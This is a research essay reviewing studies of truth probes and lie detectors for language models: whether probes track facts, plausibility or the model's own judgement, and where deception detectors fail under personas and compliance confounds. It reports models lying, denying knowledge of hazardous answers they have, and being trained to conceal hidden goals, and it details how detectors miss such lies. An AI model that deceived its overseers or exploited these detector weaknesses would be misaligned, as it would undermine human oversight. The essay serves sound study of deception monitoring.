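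Averaged across all prompts, accuracy was almost the same for obvious findings (68.2%) and counterintuitive ones (69%), but there were large differences between prompts. The combined figures for obvious and ambiguous cases follow from He's totals.

| Prompt | 8 counterintuitive cases | 18 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 70% | 73% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 97% |
| Structured reasoning | 85% | 98% |
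| Told to act as an expert | 65% | 48% |
| Told that analysts found no effect | 42% | 31% |

When the models answered directly, surprise made little difference. Reasoning improved results on both kinds of case but left a gap of 13 points between them. He suggests that the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and only partly overcomes it. The last two prompts brought the overall averages closer because they hurt performance more on the unsurprising cases. A model given the "expert" prompt, for instance, often fell back on "no significant change".

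Eight cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and the three people who checked the classification agreed only moderately about what was intuitive. The strongest model, GPT-5.2, scored 94.5% on the counterintuitive cases, about the same as on all 26, so the difficulty may mostly affect weaker models. Accuracy was unrelated to how often researchers had cited the original study, and he argues from this that the models have learned these findings but fail to use them. But citations are only a rough guide to what a model has learned, and nobody checked whether the models could recall the studies.

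Expectations can influence newer models even when the relevant evidence is in the prompt. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested models on sets of logical constraints that could not all hold at once. One solution satisfied more of the constraints, while another fitted ordinary biology better. When the prompt stated the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the solution that satisfied more of them in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 did so in 96%. When the same constraints appeared as reports from different laboratories, Claude Opus 5 often chose the biologically expected solution, while GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected. The models could evidently solve the underlying problem, so the errors came from how they read the reports. These results don't show whether the models' hidden states also favoured the expected answer.

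### The missing experiment

A test of surprising truths requires statements whose truth varies independently of whether people expect them to be true. Date comparisons are convenient because swapping the two events reverses whether the sentence is true but keeps the same words.

| Statement | Truth | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Cleopatra lived closer in time to the Moon landing than to the building of the Great Pyramid | True | Surprising |
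| Cleopatra lived closer in time to the building of the Great Pyramid than to the Moon landing | False | Expected |
| Napoleon lived closer in time to the Moon landing than to the building of the Great Pyramid | True | Expected |
| Napoleon lived closer in time to the building of the Great Pyramid than to the Moon landing | False | Surprising |

Let $s_{TE}$ be a probe's average score for expected truths, $s_{TS}$ for surprising truths, and $s_{FE}$ and $s_{FS}$ the same for falsehoods. The weights in $\tau T + \kappa C$ are then

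$$\tau = \frac{s_{TE} + s_{TS} - s_{FE} - s_{FS}}{4}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{s_{TE} + s_{FE} - s_{TS} - s_{FS}}{4}$$

A probe that responds to truth alone would have $\kappa$ near zero. The earlier $T + 2P$ probe, with scores of 3, −1, 1 and −3, gives $\tau = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$, which match its coefficients.

People who don't know the answers would have to rate how surprising each claim is, and the experimenter would have to ask the model for each date separately. Keeping only the comparisons the model already gets right would remove the cases in which expectation overrides knowledge.

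Surprising comparisons also tend to have narrow margins. Cleopatra lived about 2,500 years after the Great Pyramid was built and 2,000 years before the Moon landing, while Napoleon lived far closer to the Moon landing. A probe might miss the truth about Cleopatra simply because the comparison is harder, so the expected truths need similarly narrow margins.

The Cleopatra comparison is also a popular piece of trivia. It may have appeared many times in a model's training data, so the wording would be familiar even though the content is surprising. Less famous comparisons would avoid this problem, such as that Marco Polo lived closer in time to the Moon landing than to the fall of the Western Roman Empire. If a probe classified the Cleopatra comparison as true but not the less famous ones, familiarity would be the more likely explanation for its success.

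The experiment also needs to control for likelihood. This is feasible, since *Is This Just Fantasy?* used sentences of roughly equal estimated frequency across its four categories of event. *Shades of Zero* found that OLMo-7B seems to learn the difference between improbable and impossible events later in training than the other distinctions. Running the experiment on copies of a model saved at different stages of training would show whether probes begin to accept surprising truths at about the stage when the model learns this distinction.

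## Does a correctness probe follow the facts or the model's own judgement?

A correctness probe could follow whether a statement is true, whether the model judges it true, or whether it sounds plausible. If a probe classifies a popular misconception as true, it may be responding to how believable the statement sounds, or it may be correctly reading the judgement of a model that has learned the misconception. A probe can't supply a fact that the model lacks, but it can be more accurate than the model's verdict, because the model doesn't always use all the evidence it has when it answers. For example, the small Qwen model that answered YES to every argument still had hidden states that separated valid arguments from invalid ones.

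A probe that follows the model's judgement could help show whether the model's output contradicts that judgement, but it can't detect errors in the judgement. A probe that follows plausibility is unreliable for both purposes.

### Early disagreements between probes and answers

By 2023, several studies had found that probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Some researchers compared this to deception, as though the model knew the truth and said something else. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied where probes and answers disagreed in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The table shows accuracy for GPT-J.

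| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Cases that looked like deception, where the probe was confidently right and the model's answer was confidently wrong, were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model had low confidence. On SciQ, the probe and the model did better on different questions, so averaging them helped.

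Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. When a well-calibrated signal gives a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, but its answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. So these probes are weak evidence that a model has knowledge it doesn't express.

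The difference in calibration persists in newer models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that on trivia questions, the gap between Qwen3-14B's stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 18 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a probe. On SimpleQA, a harder set on which the model got 7% right, the gap was 66 points for stated confidence and 7.5 for the probe.

### Right answers that a model rejects

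Good calibration doesn't show whether a probe follows the facts or the model's judgement when the two conflict. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered every question eight times. The questions were maths problems or asked which actor played a character in a film. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the same model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model's judgement was fairly confident for both answers, meaning that the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 each time.

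This gives four groups of answers:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

A model that works out 14 × 14 as 197 and then says it believes this is correct has produced an answer in group C. Lu recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer, before the model saw the question about whether it was right. With $\mu_A$ to $\mu_D$ as the average hidden states of the groups, Lu defined three directions:

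$$W_{\text{mix}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

$$W_{\text{meta}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big]$$

$$W_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big]$$

$W_{\text{meta}}$ compares endorsed answers with rejected ones, and $W_{\text{truth}}$ compares correct answers with wrong ones. Their sum is exactly $W_{\text{mix}}$, which compares endorsed correct answers with rejected wrong ones. Most truth probes are trained on data dominated by these two groups, in which the model's judgement matches the facts, so they learn a direction close to $W_{\text{mix}}$.

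Groups B (correct answers that the model rejects) and C (wrong answers that it endorses) can separate the two components. A signal should score B higher if it follows the facts, and C higher if it follows the model's judgement.

Lu fitted directions on one subject and tested them on the other. The table gives the chance that a wrong answer the model endorsed scored above a correct answer it rejected. This chance would be below 0.5 for a direction that followed the facts. The middle column of figures is for an ordinary mass-mean probe, which Lu fitted using only the labels "correct" and "wrong".

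| Model | Fitted on, tested on | $W_{\text{meta}}$ | Correctness labels only | $W_{\text{truth}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, films | 0.750 | 0.722 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films, maths | 0.670 | 0.653 | 0.632 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths, films | 0.823 | 0.794 | 0.778 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films, maths | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.566 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths, films | 0.708 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films, maths | 0.781 | 0.788 | 0.785 |
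| OLMo-3-7B | Maths, films | 0.928 | 0.874 | 0.833 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films, maths | 0.776 | 0.686 | 0.559 |

The ordinary probe followed the model's judgement rather than the facts in all eight tests. So did $W_{\text{truth}}$, whose AUROC for ranking correct answers first was between 0.167 and 0.441. The same directions gave similar results on MMLU and TruthfulQA, where $W_{\text{meta}}$ predicted judgement with an AUROC of 0.544 to 0.823 and $W_{\text{truth}}$ predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.206 to 0.487.

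### Why balancing the labels did not help

The $W_{\text{truth}}$ column is the most informative because this direction gives all four groups equal weight, so endorsed answers count as much among the wrong answers as among the correct ones. This form of balanced training barely helped here. In six of the eight tests, the balanced direction was within 0.03 of the ordinary probe.

A simple model shows what this implies. Let $o$ be $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, let $s$ be $+1$ for an endorsed answer and $-1$ for a rejected one, and write the average hidden state as

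$$x = o\,c + s\,j + o\,s\,k$$

where $c$ is the vector for correctness, $j$ is the vector for judgement and $k$ is their interaction. The interaction cancels in what follows. The average score of group C minus that of group B is then

$$4\big(\|j\|^2 - \|c\|^2\big) \ \text{ for } W_{\text{mix}}, \qquad 4\big(j \cdot c - \|c\|^2\big) \ \text{ for } W_{\text{truth}}$$

The mixed direction follows whichever vector is longer. $W_{\text{truth}}$ can follow judgement only if $j$ and $c$ overlap, because when they are at right angles, $j \cdot c$ is zero and correct answers score higher. But even when Lu fitted $W_{\text{truth}}$ on some questions and tested it on others from the same subject, it ranked wrong endorsed answers first in seven of eight cases, with the exception of Llama on maths (AUROC 0.693 for correctness). The overlap therefore seems to lie in the models' representations.

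The yes-or-no labels may explain part of it. Suppose a model endorses correct answers a little more firmly than wrong ones, and rejects the correct ones a little less firmly. The difference between correct and wrong answers within each column of the four-group table would then be a difference in judgement, and $W_{\text{truth}}$ would be a second judgement direction. Comparing only answers with nearly the same probability of "Yes" would test this.

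$W_{\text{truth}}$ can contain information about truth even when its AUROC is below 0.5. Lu fitted the scores of all four groups with one weight for correctness and one for judgement, comparing answers to the same question. For the transferred $W_{\text{truth}}$, the weight on correctness was positive in every test, between 0.10 and 0.23. The weight on judgement was two to four times as large, between 0.35 and 0.69. This pattern matches the earlier $T + 2P$ probe, with judgement in place of plausibility.

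### Judgement, likelihood and plausibility

Lu tested whether the result could be explained by models endorsing the answers they find most probable. Lu removed from each score the part that the answer's length and average log-probability could predict. The effect, measured as the AUROC of $W_{\text{meta}}$ for judgement minus that of $W_{\text{truth}}$ for correctness, ranged from 0.138 to 0.761 before this correction and from 0.180 to 0.751 after it.

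The film questions give even clearer evidence that the probes don't simply track likelihood. On these questions, all four models tended to assign a higher probability to the correct answers they rejected than to the wrong answers they endorsed (AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.69), yet the probes favoured the wrong answers. The direction doesn't just encode the word "Yes" either. When Lu had the models judge MMLU and TruthfulQA answers with the letters X and Y, and swapped the letters' meanings, the effect kept its sign in all 16 tests, although four had too few correct but rejected answers to be conclusive.

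Plausibility is harder to exclude. A model may endorse 197 as the product of 14 and 14 because it looks reasonable, and Lu notes that self-judgement may draw on familiarity and fluency as well as on evidence for the answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes stated confidence, in the models and task it studied, as "a binary plausibility filter on the output", even though a probe could detect that the computation behind the answer had gone wrong. If judgements generally work this way, a probe that follows them also indirectly follows plausibility. Separating judgement from plausibility would require independent ratings of how believable each answer is, which Lu's experiment did not include.

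### How unusual are the conflict cases?

Lu's sample is a small and unusual subset of the models' answers. From 17,856 film questions, Qwen2.5-7B produced only 912 usable pairs, about 5%. A question was included only if the model sometimes answered it correctly and sometimes incorrectly, so the model had probably learned the answer poorly. By Lu's counts, the models judged between 55% and 76% of the retained answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama rejected two-thirds of its own correct answers about films.

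The network may therefore have had little evidence that a correctness direction could use. When a model knows a fact well, its judgement and the truth usually agree, so a probe that follows the judgement is usually right. The results show what these directions follow when the two conflict, but not how often a probe would be wrong in ordinary use. The two conflicted in 25% to 45% of the retained answers, and such conflicts are presumably rarer elsewhere.

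The restriction to confident judgements matters less. Lu repeated the analysis with every answer the models had judged, regardless of confidence, and the effect had the expected sign in 228 of 280 combinations of model, layer and test, compared with 252 at the original threshold. Lu tested only differences between averages, which is a more serious limit. A probe trained to find correct answers among the conflict cases might do better, and so might a probe on a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

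### Is there information beyond the verdict?

Larger models seem to carry some information about correctness that is missing from their verdicts. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge, with a single Yes or No, whether each program was correct. They checked the programs with automated tests and used a probe to predict whether each verdict was right.

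On one set of programming problems, the gpt-oss probe reached an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.569 for the model's confidence in its verdict. But about 80% of these programs passed the tests, while the model accepted only 45%, so most of its rejections were wrong. Given these rates and the model's accuracy, a signal containing only the verdict would reach about 0.81. The probe's high score is therefore weak evidence that it detected anything beyond the verdict.

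Qwen3-Coder's verdicts on C++ programs are a better test. By the same calculation, the verdict alone would score about 0.73, while the probe scored 0.874, so the hidden states must have contained additional information that helped identify wrong verdicts.

That information did not transfer well. A Qwen probe trained on algorithmic puzzles fell to 0.480 on practical programming tasks. Changing the programming language had a smaller effect, lowering the average from 0.761 to 0.668. Campos and colleagues also tested a probe limited to six dimensions of the hidden state that controlled the Yes-or-No verdict, and it fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. So in Qwen3-Coder the part tied to the verdict transferred best, much as in Lu's experiment, although gpt-oss showed no such advantage.

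A correctness probe can also do well by tracking the difficulty of the question, rather than the truth of a particular answer or the model's judgement of it. When Campos and colleagues compared Qwen's verdicts on programs for the same problem, in a new programming language, the AUROC was only about 0.62. The probes were mostly detecting problems on which the model was an unreliable judge. Lu's pairs largely avoid this because each question has one correct and one wrong answer.

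In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own correctness that another model's hidden states lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden states that either that model or a different one produced from the question alone. Across the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage, possibly because the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong. On factual questions, they were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time.

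Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, using a model's own hidden states instead of the other model's usually raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034. The advantage grew in later layers, as expected if it came from recalling facts. On maths questions there was no consistent advantage. A 32-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern. A model's hidden states do contain some private information, but most of what these probes used was also available from another model reading the same question.

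*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* adds that hidden states early in a model's reasoning are weak predictors of correctness across questions after controlling for difficulty, but can still separate two answers to the same question. This suggests that these states contain some information about the particular answer, even if the usual scores exaggerate how much.

Part of that information is also separate from confidence. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the hidden states of two models into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Some features were more active when a model was confidently wrong than when it was confidently right. The difference was always below 0.8 standard deviations, while the strongest features for uncertainty differed by more than 6. Switching off the features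 specific to errors barely changed the models' accuracy, so the models seem to make little use of them. In the earlier formula, this looks like a short $c$ beside a long $j$, although Patel and colleagues measured uncertainty rather than endorsement.

### Different measures of judgement

Lu's measure of judgement comes from a single yes-or-no question, and other measures can give different results. Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Later, the models decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models tested without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o, confidence ratings on a scale of verbal labels predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. The probability of the chosen answer predicted correctness better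 (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80) than stated confidence did (0.51 to 0.68).

The models could produce this gap just by withholding any answer whose confidence fell below some threshold. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Endorsing an answer may therefore reflect a readiness to stand by it more than an assessment of the evidence. In Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the directions for the decision and for correctness were also roughly at right angles, which extends the split to models larger than Lu's.

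The measures can diverge further in conversation. *Not One Belief* compared four of them on the same trivia answers from Qwen2.5-7B, before and after a user disputed the answer and proposed a plausible wrong one. The table gives each measure's AUROC for detecting whether the model's current answer was correct.

| Signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.852 | 0.630 |
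| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Before the user objected, P(True), the probe and the likelihood were about equally accurate. Afterwards, P(True) was as accurate as before, but the probe and the likelihood had lost most of their predictive value. So the probe was evidently not just measuring the judgement that P(True) expresses.

The probe's score and P(True) also diverged when the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer. P(True) rose by only 0.01 on average, while the probe's score rose by 0.32 on questions outside its training data. This fits the idea that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, but some of the rise may occur because scores run from 0 to 1 and those for wrong answers tend to start low, which leaves them more room to rise. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3 8B but did not hold up in four other models. A probe that disagrees with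 one measure of a model's judgement may agree with another, so its disagreement with P(True) is not evidence that it follows the facts.

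## Where do lie detectors go wrong?

A probe that follows a model's judgement might make a good lie detector, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it.

A lie therefore need not be false. In Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the guards find the man there. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. But someone who sincerely repeats a false report about an enemy's weapons is mistaken, not lying.

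Lies can sound plausible, and most liars try to make sure theirs do. A detector that flags implausible statements as lies and accepts plausible ones would miss these lies.

| Statement and speaker | A lie? | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia", from someone who thinks so | No | Honest, right |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia", from someone who knows it is Canberra | Yes | Honest, wrong |
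| "Cleopatra lived closer in time to the Moon landing than to the building of the Great Pyramid", from a historian | No | Lie, wrong |
| "The Earth is a perfect square", from an astronomer trying to fool a child | Yes | Lie, right |

A lie detector that tracks plausibility would miss any convincing lie and accuse honest people who had surprising news. It would be right about plausible truths and implausible lies only by luck, since it has no information about what the speakers believe.

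Researchers who study language models usually call a statement a lie if the model believes it is false. They don't require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish. They infer what the model believes from what it says when it has no reason to lie.

### The same words, honest and dishonest

Some lies use exactly the same words as an honest answer, so a detector that judged only how plausible the reply sounded could do no better than chance at telling them apart. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case in Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers from four models. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that earlier checks showed they could answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, 78 of the lies and 112 of the honest replies read exactly "I do not know the answer."

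Al Zami and colleagues first tried directions based on role-play, which they computed by averaging the model's hidden states while it played deceptive characters and subtracting the average for honest ones. On the identical replies, their three main directions did no better in Llama than random directions might. The directions had mostly responded to wording, which is a strong cue in the full dataset. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge separates that dataset's lies from its honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916.

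They then built a direction for knowledge by writing 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, putting the same denial after each one, and taking the difference between the two sets' average hidden states. This direction separated lies from honest denials with the same wording in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. It may partly reflect the kind of question, because a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which two models denied having the same hidden goal, one of them falsely. A probe trained on broad data told the two denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

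In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide a belief or a habit. One type of model acts as though the user is female. It uses feminine verb forms when asked to translate an account of a trip to the bakery into French, but if the user asks directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. An assistant could plausibly say this, and the same model can say it honestly about the user's age or hair colour.

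They tested three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning:

- The Goldowsky-Dill probe learns from factual statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state at the model's yes-or-no reply to the question "did you lie?"
- The third detector uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions.

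The three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.85 on lies the model was prompted to tell. On lies it was trained to tell, these fell to 0.52, 0.65 and 0.50, where chance is 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary requests no longer separated the two well.

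A detector can also appear to fail because the model isn't lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may have learned a reflex that involves no belief. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed something that contradicted what they said. They therefore kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed such a belief. That reasoning was part of the training, so it is imperfect evidence, but the models also acted on their hidden beliefs in tasks unlike those they were trained on.

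### Characters who believe false things

A model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat. This is probably not a lie by the traditional definition, just as an actor's lines are not lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is trying to deceive anyone. They also show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. If the belief has changed, the model's false answer would be sincere.

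*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. This definition doesn't depend on why the model made the statement, because someone who reads that foul air causes cholera is misinformed whatever the reason. To establish the default belief, the researchers sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and dropped questions where its answer was factually wrong.

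The dataset has 15 personas with false beliefs. Five are real-world (such as an astrologer), five are fictional (such as a wizard from Harry Potter), and five are historical (such as an astronomer who thinks the Sun orbits the Earth). Each persona has about 100 yes-or-no questions that it would get wrong, 1,486 in all. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered every question once as the ordinary assistant and once as the persona, for a total of 8,916 responses. The persona prompts were short, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and did not specify which answer to give.

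In this form of the data, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the prompt. The true answer also had the higher likelihood as text in 83% of pairs.

In a second version, von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers under the same persona prompt. The flat-earther says in one example that the Earth is flat and in the other that it is round. The prompt no longer predicts the label, and the other cues now favor the false answer, because a flat-earther is less likely to give the true answer and giving it violates the instruction to be one.

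### Eight earlier probes and three further tests

They tested eight earlier probes, which differ mainly in their training data:

- The Marks/Bürger truth probe learned from plain true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, including negated ones.
- The Goldowsky-Dill and Zou "RepE" probes learned from true facts that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest.
- The Goldowsky-Dill role-play probe learned from characters with a reason to lie or to tell the truth.
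- The Did-You-Lie probe is the one from Cooney and colleagues.
- The DolusChat probe learned from nearly 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies, in pairs that share a prompt.
- Two minimal probes each use a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" or "Are you being deceptive?", and the difference between the hidden states for "yes" and "no".

They also adapted the Marks/Bürger probe to conversations by putting its statements in the assistant's reply and reading the marker that ends the reply. They call this version the Marks/Bürger lie probe.

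To find out what the probes were measuring, they built three more datasets in which truth always conflicts with some other property:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game that awards a point for each factually wrong answer. After 16 rounds, most of them answered wrongly, it strongly expects the next answer to be wrong too. The false answer was more likely than the true one in every pair.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that her reply may or may not agree with this. A probe that follows the character's belief should score "13" as more honest than "42".
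- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table shows AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, sorted from lowest to highest score under a shared persona. It omits the two minimal probes because they failed even when each answer had its own prompt, scoring 0.549 and 0.196.

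| Probe | Own prompt | Shared persona | Compliance | Likelihood | Persona belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 | 0.399 | 0.747 |
| Marks/Bürger truth | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 | 0.982 | 0.621 |
| Goldowsky-Dill role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.720 | 0.640 |
| Zou RepE | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 | 0.588 | 1.000 |
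| Marks/Bürger lie | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 1.000 | 0.791 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes seemed to work well when each answer had its own prompt, but under a shared persona, the Goldowsky-Dill RepE and Did-You-Lie probes fell below chance. One of the two answers being out of place doesn't fully explain these low scores. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, one was just as out of place, but the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.991 and the Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe 0.819.

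The Marks/Bürger truth probe passes the likelihood test (0.982) but almost completely reverses the answers on compliance (0.070). It evidently measures more than how probable the text is, which agrees with the earlier results on negated statements. However, each question in the game comes with a line giving the correct answer, so a probe could pass the likelihood test by checking whether the reply contradicts that line, without using any knowledge stored in the model.

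The Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe has a different weakness. It scored 0.399 on likelihood, so it tended to rank the more probable, false answer higher. Its training data partly explain this. All of its training statements are true and only the instruction before them differs, so the probe never had to tell a true statement from a false one. The data also leave out the last five tokens of each statement, which often determine whether it is true.

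### Why might a truth probe follow compliance?

The Marks/Bürger truth probe's training statements contain no instructions, so it can't have learned about compliance directly. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the link between truth and compliance comes from the language model. Developers train models to be honest, so a false statement goes against that training, and the model may represent dishonesty and disobedience similarly. Another possibility is that the probe detects a general signal that a reply is acceptable, like the one that might connect "valid" with "true". The answer "(13)", for example, is correct arithmetic but an unacceptable reply.

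Like the earlier $T + 2P$ probe, a probe that scores near zero on conflict cases may still contain information about truth. Weighting compliance even slightly more than truth could reverse nearly every pair, so the score is of little use for estimating the size of the difference.

This may be why the same training recipe gives such different results in different models. On persona belief, the Marks/Bürger lie probe scored 0.791 in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4. The examples in each test are very similar, so a small change in the weights can reverse the classification of nearly all of them together. The truth probe's success on likelihood also varies by model. It scored 0.956 in Gemma 3 but only 0.592 in Gemma 4.

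Many lie detectors are trained on lies that a prompt asked for, so they could score higher by detecting compliance with the prompt. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the detector for DolusChat had an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.98 on the 70B version. It was almost perfect on the deceptive replies that followed an instruction to deceive, but it barely distinguished spontaneous deception from truthful replies.

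### Training on forced wrong answers

To correct these faults, von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe, a logistic regression like most of the others. They trained it on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, some of them negated, and on a third type of example, in which the model is told always to answer "No" and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled dishonest. Between the two, the model gave more than 99% of the probability to "No", the obedient but false reply, so a probe can't get these labels right by following likelihood or compliance.

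The new probe had a perfect score on all three tests in Llama and scored at least 0.988 on them in the two Gemma models. Von Klinski and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from these properties. The probe's score of 0.976 in Llama under a shared persona is better evidence, because the training data contain no personas. It scored almost the same, 0.978, when both answers followed the assistant prompt, as expected if the probe is unaffected by the character the model is playing. Under a shared persona, it scored 0.900 in Gemma 3 and 0.988 in Gemma 4, although the DolusChat probe scored slightly higher in Gemma 3, at 0.934.

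Changing one part of the recipe at a time shows where the improvement came from in Llama:

| Version | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger truth, read at the statement's last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Same probe, read at the marker that ends the reply | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| With the statements in an assistant's reply | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With forced wrong answers added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

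Most of the gain under a shared persona came from reading a different token. The forced wrong answers then raised the score from 0.885 to 0.975 and completely removed the failure on compliance. (All four versions use only cities and Spanish words. Adding chemical symbols made almost no difference.)

None of these tests separates truth from plausibility. Most of the personas' claims are highly implausible to a modern reader, such as the claim that skull shape shows whether someone is a liar. A probe that measured plausibility by the ordinary assistant's standards would label them false under any persona prompt. The new training examples don't separate truth from plausibility either. For example, the claim that oxygen has the symbol O is both true and plausible, whatever the model is instructed to say. The new probe may therefore be very good at detecting claims that are implausible by the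 ordinary assistant's standards.

The detector's weakest results came from fiction. In Llama, the wizard and a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek* had the lowest scores, 0.892 and 0.894 under a shared persona. In Gemma 3, the wizard's score was only 0.693, so a false answer outranked a true one in about three out of ten comparisons. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model may not fully separate the facts of these worlds from real ones, because the worlds are internally consistent and extensively described in training text. If so, the errors come from coherence and familiarity rather than plausibility, since few people would find it plausible that a winged horse is a living animal. But well-documented historical theories should then have low scores too, and in Llama all of the historical personas scored at least 0.983.

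Likelihood, persona belief and compliance can't be the only confounds. In Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe had a perfect score when each answer had its own prompt and scored at least 0.990 on all three tests, but it scored only 0.171 under a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain to be found. One may be the question the probe relies on. If a convinced flat-earther character says that the Earth is round, the right answer to "did you lie?" is "yes" from the character's point of view. On that reading, the probe detects the character's insincerity, and it fails only because von Klinski and colleagues define lying by the assistant's beliefs. The test with Nora might miss this because its prompt only describes her private belief and never has the model argue for it.

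### Do models believe what their characters say?

Experiments can partly answer whether role-played falsehoods are sincere. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* had models role-play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and used two kinds of false statement for each. The first kind were claims that people of the time believed, such as that an invisible "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The second kind were claims on matching topics that people of the time would also have rejected. Because both kinds are false, a probe that responds only to truth should treat them alike.

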